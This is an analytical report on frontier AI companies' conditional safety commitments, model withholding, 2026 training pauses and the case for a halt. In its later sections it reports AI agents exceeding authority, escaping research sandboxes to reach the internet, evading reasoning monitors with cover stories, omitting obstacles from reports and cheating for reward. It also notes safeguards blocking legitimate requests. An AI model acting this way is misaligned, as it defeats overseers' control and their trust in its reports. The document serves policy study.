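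Suppose the board in the opening case promises to withdraw its model if testers find that it can break into a hospital network by itself. Withdrawal would cost $1 billion. If the optimistic team puts the chance of such a finding at one in a million, it expects the promise to cost $1,000 and has little reason to object. If the pessimistic team puts the chance at one in twenty, it expects a cost of $50 million and may consider that a fair price for preventing a disaster.

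The teams still have to trust the same test. If the test wrongly finds the ability in 5% of safe models, the optimistic team also expects to lose about $50 million and get nothing in return.

A conditional commitment has four parts. The examples here come from Anthropic's policy on chemical and biological weapons:

1. **Trigger:** the model can significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make and use such a weapon.
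2. **Test:** the company runs quick tests of the model's biological knowledge and supports longer laboratory trials.
3. **Required safeguard:** the company must have filters that block dangerous requests, along with protection against theft of the weights.
4. **Duty to stop:** if the safeguards are not ready, the company must not release the model, or must not continue training it.

### The first promises

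Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what models that capable would require.

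OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it called a "living document". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risk below them.

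OpenAI originally said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. After it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it could release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that it would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, found the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards worked. It concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

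| Policy | When the company would stop | Main exception or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023–2025 | It lacks adequate safeguards for a model capable of catastrophic harm | Anthropic can revise the policy, and warned that it might if rivals made no similar promises |
| OpenAI, 2023 | The risk of releasing the model is above "medium" | OpenAI can revise the policy |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A model nears a critical ability before safeguards are ready | The company may take other steps instead; since 2025, its compliance may also depend on rivals |
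| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The company cannot keep the risk below its thresholds | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |

Anthropic also changed its policy several times before the major rewrite of 2026. In October 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened the gap between full assessments from three months to six, because it said the shorter gap had left staff too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it decided that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the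 reasons were good. But a promise to stop is much weaker than it sounds if the company can redefine the test or the safeguard shortly before a threshold matters.

### Scoring the promises

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The paper gives quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

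Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, which means much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting practices their rivals already had. The gap was widest in governance, where matching the best scores would have earned 75% and the median company scored 20%.

Stelling and colleagues think a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot put the required safeguards in place. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An outsider could not use such a policy to predict when the company would pause, or to show afterwards that it should have.

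The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their behaviour. They also involve judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. A company with a vague policy might still act cautiously, but outsiders couldn't hold it to doing so.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

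For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic's recommendation to developers is much stricter than its own plan. It recommends that they make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work, examine its models for dangerous goals and publish what it finds. Anthropic could carry out this plan in full and still be unable to make the argument.

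The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic sets public safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but the goals are not firm commitments. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model above the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted too much of it for readers to judge the risk.

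A duty to delay survives in two situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a model above the automated-research threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
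| The race is close and at least one competitor cannot make that argument | No duty to delay |

The last of the three situations is the most dangerous, because several companies have very capable models and at least one of those companies is careless.

In the policy's introduction, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections might set the pace. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave as further reasons that governments had acted slowly and that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

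Anthropic also doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards by itself. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that honesty about these limits was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow. GovAI valued the new reports, though they rely largely on what the company says about itself, and worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Harsher critics answered that publishing information about a danger does nothing to stop a company from training the next model.

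The ambiguity of the tests is a weak reason to drop the pledge. Under the old policy, Anthropic handled doubtful cases by adding the safeguards anyway, and it reported that the level 3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost. The difficulty of the higher levels is a better reason, because a company that cannot build the required safeguard would have to stop indefinitely while its rivals continue. The pledge might still have been worth keeping if stopping would have persuaded others to stop too, but Anthropic had little evidence that it would.

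### Later revisions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, partly addresses the missing duty. It adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy does not cover, so the company could still decide against a pause. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can now approve outside reviewers and request a review. However, Anthropic had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest.

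*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic updated its Roadmap in October and planned to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI can be built safely, but promised that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

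That promise commits the company to stop at a certain point but includes no test for whether that point has been reached. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he would recognise that safe development had become impossible. Anthropic has also adopted a rule that is much easier to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. This rule does not depend on anyone's estimate of the danger, but the wait will be too short if the tests take longer than 14 days.

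OpenAI began revising its approach after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. On 18 August, it said it would extend the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. It had already paused some training, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant amount of Astra research would stay paused until it met a tougher security standard.

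OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a small conditional commitment with all four parts. An automated system monitors models as they work and alerts staff if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't proved that the danger is real. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work requires. It also came late, since OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

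By November, OpenAI had introduced safety reviews. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but OpenAI did not guarantee a second opinion on every decision.

### Who decides that the trigger has gone off

Companies judge for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the risk.

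The wording of a trigger can matter as much as the test result. Suppose the trigger is a 20% success rate at a certain cyberattack, and a model succeeds in 2 of 20 trials. The measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28%. A company that promised to stop if it could not rule out a 20% rate would stop, while one that promised to stop only after proof of that rate would continue.

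OpenAI and its critics have already disagreed about such wording. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply required safeguards against misalignment to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the models in the Hugging Face attack, which reportedly operated on their own for days, would seem to meet this condition.

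Outside measurement might not settle such disputes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the automated-research threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR later estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 times, with a range that extended above two, but it used a different starting period. Even with the company's internal data, outsiders could not have said for certain whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

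### What it costs to break or change a promise

A company can usually avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic's board can approve a new policy after consulting the Trust, and the company may publish it on the day it takes effect. A notice period of several months would give employees, customers and governments time to object. It would also delay improvements, though a company could exempt changes that only make the policy stricter.

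California's SB 53 gives some promises legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion soon after its stock market debut in November 2026, so a $1 million fine would be less than a millionth of its value.

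Suppose a company would lose $500 million by keeping a promise to delay, and has a 50% chance of getting caught if it breaks the promise. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is only $500,000. Keeping the promise would make financial sense only if getting caught also cost the company almost $1 billion in lost customers, staff or investors.

Companies can also leave their most ambitious promises out of the framework they write to comply with the law. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and Mowshowitz complains that this allows one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A company that breaks a promise made only in its voluntary framework may face no fine.

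Reputation may provide a stronger incentive. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was delaying its next model. So investors do not always punish caution, but one market reaction to a short delay is weak evidence of how they would treat a long one.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A promise that depends on competitors' safeguards may not take effect even when all of them are careful. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, all with strong safeguards, and an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. The chance of obtaining it about all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. There is therefore a 59% chance that the duty to match their safeguards would not apply, because Anthropic could not confirm that all four had strong ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will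 often lack the information to confirm this.

If one company uses an exception in its policy to relax its safeguards because a rival has done so, a third company can cite them both. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively in this way. OpenAI allows its exception only if the overall risk does not rise, but that condition is too hard to verify to prevent this reliably.

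OpenAI now proposes common standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says it paused its training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common standards would remove much of that uncertainty if outsiders could check compliance. But the scores OpenAI has published for its preferred measure of capability come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

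Amodei's proposed legislation would take the final decision away from the companies. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine each frontier model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. A company could not waive this rule by revising its own policy, and the rule would also bind its domestic competitors. Regulators would still face the same ambiguous test results, so the law would also have to specify whether a model may proceed when nobody can rule out the danger.

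## Models released, restricted and shelved, 2019 to 2026

Developers have already had to decide what to do with models whose dangers they could not rule out. In four prominent cases since 2019, a developer finished a model and then held back some or all of it:

| Model | What the developer withheld | Who still had access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | The weights of the largest version | A few research partners | Nine months |
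| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | The whole model | Selected organisations | Two months, until Anthropic released a public model of the same class |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | The most advanced cyber functions | A small group of testers, then more defenders | No fixed end |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | The whole model | Only OpenAI | OpenAI released a successor instead, 50 days later |

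### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019 OpenAI published a version with 124 million weights but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because the company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Staff had seen the full model write convincing passages but could only guess how people would misuse it.

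OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019, looking for signs of misuse before each step. In November it published the full model, having found no strong evidence of misuse. In tests, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already available, so the last step added little. Some risk remained, because outside researchers had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

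The delay kept most researchers from studying the full model for nine months, and critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. It also gave OpenAI less control than it seemed to, since in August two computer science graduates announced that they had trained their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing power.

GPT-2 now looks harmless. The lack of observed misuse may mean that the model was too weak to be useful to criminals, that the delay in its release helped people prepare, or that some misuse went unnoticed.

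### From restricting a model to restricting its uses

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. It gave access to around fifty organisations, mainly ones that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Smaller firms and independent researchers also had vulnerable software but could not use the model to check it. Even with restricted access, the model could still be stolen, be misused by someone at a chosen organisation, or act on its own.

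In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for approved users. It did the same with version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

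Anthropic had therefore moved from withholding a model to withholding some of its uses. This gives the public most of the benefits, but any customer who gets past Fable's safeguards can misuse it in ways that previously required access to an approved Mythos Preview account.

The safeguards also block some harmless work, and Anthropic acknowledged that customers had complained about this. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports the company's claim that the safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are true, Anthropic took about two months to more than halve these mistaken blocks without giving up any protection. Outsiders would need to test the safeguards to confirm this.

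### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI told the White House in advance that it would delay Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber concerns. On 7 August, OpenAI had announced only that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, but by 1 September it had concluded that Astra had them.

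OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. A separate test used 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws to reduce the chance that Astra had seen them in training. Astra also found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about.

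OpenAI nevertheless began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. It let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work and planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added filters and monitoring.

In tests that used known tricks to obtain forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 59%. The attacker would still have to get past the filters and avoid detection.

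OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, so that the model could cheat instead of solving them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document describing the model's safety tests, to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra behaved better than Sol in the tests, but that its written reasoning was less useful for monitoring it. The better test results are less reassuring if monitors were also less likely to notice failures.

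OpenAI warned that the monitors safeguarding Astra might interrupt users' legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the interrupted action and continue, but if a business has connected its own software to Astra, the task stops.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

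Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". If a user asks for a program to be repaired and the model lacks permission to open a file it needs, a lazy model gives up, a better one looks for another permitted method or asks the user, and an overly persistent one bypasses the restriction. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the persistence that made it more useful may also have made it more likely to exceed its authority.

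OpenAI withheld only part of the 6.1 series. On 26 October it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covering GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a better score than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on professional tasks, at a fraction of the cost. Shelving one version evidently did not stop OpenAI from competing, though customers had to wait for the improvements.

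Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A similar fault was one of the reasons OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was comparing the new version with GPT-6 Astra, so it may still have been much better than the shelved one. But the delay did not make it better in this respect than the model already on sale.

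GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores should therefore worry people, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. This makes the scores weaker evidence, but they do not show that the model's behaviour outside tests has become worse.

### Three pauses in training

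In the summer and September of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their instructions during training or testing and reached outside computer systems without permission. Both companies responded by stopping some of their work:

| Pause | What stopped | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, although the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
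| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Cybersecurity tests run by outsiders, and the riskier reinforcement learning tasks | After several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | After 11 days, on 1 October |

OpenAI's August pause gave engineers time to isolate and monitor research systems better. They had already stopped running frontier models in research systems where the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. They then examined each kind of work and moved safety research to the more secure systems first. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused great cost and delay. After restarting the largest run, it still held back some smaller experiments.

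OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, OpenAI directed teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems.

ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of some agents escaping their restricted environments, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with each other when they should have been isolated. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors, and it repaired the weaknesses before resuming training.

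One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had fixed the mistake in February without realising it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The pause therefore also helped other companies, which could install the updated software once OpenAI had reported the flaw.

These results are good evidence that a short pause can lead to useful safety work, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had done enough to resume. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

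OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, so outsiders could not challenge the decision before it took effect. The condition for resuming was OpenAI's own confidence, which nobody else could measure.

The two OpenAI pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if the company had made no progress during that time, a competitor three months behind would still have been about two months behind. Short pauses are therefore easier for a leading company to accept, but these two are little evidence of whether it would accept one lasting a year.

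### The risk that stays inside the company

OpenAI distinguishes two ways a model like Astra could cause serious cyber harm. A malicious person could use it, or the model could act without authorization. Withholding a release deals mainly with the first. It doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while the developer trains it, tests it or uses it for research.

| Source of risk | Effect of withholding release | Effect of pausing training |
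|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse the model | Falls greatly, but theft remains possible | Little change for models already on sale |
| The model exceeds its authority while working | Falls for customers, remains for the developer | Remains if staff keep using existing models |
| The model exceeds its authority during training | Remains | Stops while the pause lasts |
| The model helps build a more dangerous successor | Remains | Falls, but staff can still use existing models to prepare the next run |

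Internal use can be especially dangerous because a model may have access to the developer's code, computers and training systems. Suppose customers give a model 100 million tasks a week, each with a 1 in 100 billion chance of leading to a severe incident. Staff give it 1 million, each with a 1 in a billion chance because the model has more access. Each group contributes a 0.1% weekly risk, so withholding the release would remove only half the total. If the company used the spare computing power to double its internal work, the total risk would return to its original level.

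By November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep the companies' strongest models internal permanently. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

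Some of the employees' concerns were technical. During reinforcement learning, a more capable model may get better at earning rewards by cheating or bypassing safeguards. Researchers also told Mills that some advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. If so, a company that used such a model only internally would be relying on safeguards that its own researchers doubted.

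An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses its own models, and that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Anthropic applies the same reasoning when it waits 14 days before using a new model to research future ones. Its decision to postpone its next release to January does not by itself remove the internal risk.

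Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people are also too few to show what most of the staff think. But OpenAI's published results support part of their account. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had also used the model internally before releasing it, with controls similar to those for customers.

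There is still a good argument for keeping some models internal. Giving millions of people access creates many opportunities for misuse, and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely. A model that can find software flaws could also help defenders before attackers have a similar one. But secrecy makes it harder for independent researchers to find a model's faults, and it gives the company sole use of abilities that could increase its power over everyone else.

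A compromise is to let outsiders use a model only through products designed for particular tasks. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) describes this as a way to provide benefits in science and business without giving customers the model's full abilities. For example, a hospital could use such a product to analyse medical data but not to attack a network. This would reduce misuse, but the developer would still have to control the full model.

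### Judging whether withholding worked

None of the four models is known to have caused a catastrophe, but four cases are too few to show that the risk was low. Even if each decision had carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, there would have been a 6% chance of avoiding one all four times. The models also differed too much to form a useful record. GPT-2 wrote text, while Astra could break into computers and act for long periods without help.

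The harm that withholding prevented is equally difficult to estimate, because nobody observed what would have happened after an immediate release. Anthropic's early access programme may have let defenders fix flaws before criminals could exploit them, but criminals might never have found some of those flaws anyway. The developers also chose which models to restrict and published much of the evidence themselves, so these cases may not represent decisions that went badly or that the public never heard about.

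The clearest evidence about the effects of delay comes from what developers did with the time. During the September pause, OpenAI found and closed escape routes, which removed some specific dangers. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge, because the available results compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra but not with the shelved version. Publishing results from the same tests for all three models would show whether the 50-day wait reduced the faults that caused it. An outside team could then run tests that OpenAI had not used while improving the model, to check that the model had not merely learned to pass the old ones.

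## Slowing or halting development: the arguments tested

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in training lasted weeks, and each bound only the company that chose it. A halt would bind every developer and have no fixed end. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) call for one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned for years about AI more capable than people. Their argument comes down to four premises:

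1. An AI system more capable than people could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
2. Present methods cannot show that a particular system will not do so.
3. Safeguards that people add after building such a system would come too late.
4. Governments can enforce a halt, and researchers can use the time well.

Someone who accepts the first three but rejects the fourth has good reason to be afraid but no reason to think a halt would help.

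MIRI's research agenda, by Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares a halt with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
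| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow each other's projects by threatening to sabotage them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the favourable ones in the first row assume that the halt works. The two researchers admit that a halt would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy. If one country secretly broke the agreement, the world could face many of the dangers of a national project without knowing it.

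They also distinguish between having an off switch, meaning the legal and technical ability to stop, and deciding to use it. People who doubt that AI is about to become dangerous can still want the off switch because it keeps open the option of stopping later.

### Ability, goals and proof

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose the goals that result. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because it contained energy. People later invented sweeteners with no calories. A system far more capable than people might likewise pursue something its developers never intended, and take resources that people need to survive.

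A critic can reply that a highly able AI system would not necessarily be powerful, because it has to act through computers, factories and people, all of which others can watch or stop. Amodei also argues that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of developers and societies, and so rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes the danger more seriously than this critic does. He writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI would be very dangerous if it surpassed people in enough abilities, even if not in all of them. He expects agents to be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure without a body, and to get help from people by bargaining, trickery or blackmail. Amodei's point is also compatible with the first premise, since some developers might choose badly.

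People have much better grounds for expecting costly damage than irreversible damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible, but countries could recover from it.

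Pachocki largely concedes the second premise. He says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. Its evaluations show that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

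But researchers may need more capable systems to solve these problems. Pachocki cites training models on human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring as safety methods that grew out of general AI progress. Chain-of-thought monitoring depended on reasoning models, so a halt before their invention would have prevented it.

A halt would also have prevented the models that need such monitoring. Researchers still have more to learn from existing models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, they could do years of useful work without building anything stronger. The objection is more persuasive if the worst problems appear only in systems more capable than today's, which is why Bostrom preferred a short pause once such a system exists.

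### Learning from failures and defending against attacks

Safety researchers develop their methods on systems that people can still control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that those methods would have to work the first time on a system that could escape control, because nobody could correct a failure.

Developers can answer that capabilities grow gradually, so a failure in one model gives them warning of problems in the next. OpenAI repaired its research systems after its agents escaped, and Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a method that worked before will probably work again.

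Small steps reduce the danger without removing it. If each new model had a 1% chance of defeating its safeguards beyond repair, the chance that at least one of 20 models would do so would be 18%. The steps may also become larger if AI takes over more of the research. The third premise is therefore plausible but unproven, and people would have to decide whether to accept it before anyone had built the system that could settle it.

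Pachocki considers defence the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Defenders may need them to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. A company that stopped while others continued might leave its customers exposed to attacks that only a stronger model could prevent.

The need for defence is a better argument against stopping alone than against a halt that binds everyone. If nobody builds a stronger attacker, defenders have less need of a stronger model. They would still face attackers who use existing models, but they could use those models too. Pachocki thinks there is now a brief opportunity to use them to secure critical systems. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can always keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must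 not become an excuse for recklessness.

### When a rival will stop

The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on whether rivals would join it. Suppose developers A and B must each choose whether to stop or continue. The invented payoffs below show what each outcome is worth to A, and B's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 80 | 0 |
| A continues | 50 | 20 |

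If B stops, A does better by stopping too, because it values safety more than a lead. If B continues, A does better by continuing. Let q be the chance that B stops. A should stop if 80q is greater than 50q + 20(1 − q), which holds when q is above 40%. Each developer stops only if it expects the other to stop, so a convincing promise could be enough to get both to stop.

Now suppose the lead is worth 100 instead of 50. A does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 20 each, although each would have got 80 if both had stopped. A promise to stop is no longer enough, because each would gain by breaking it.

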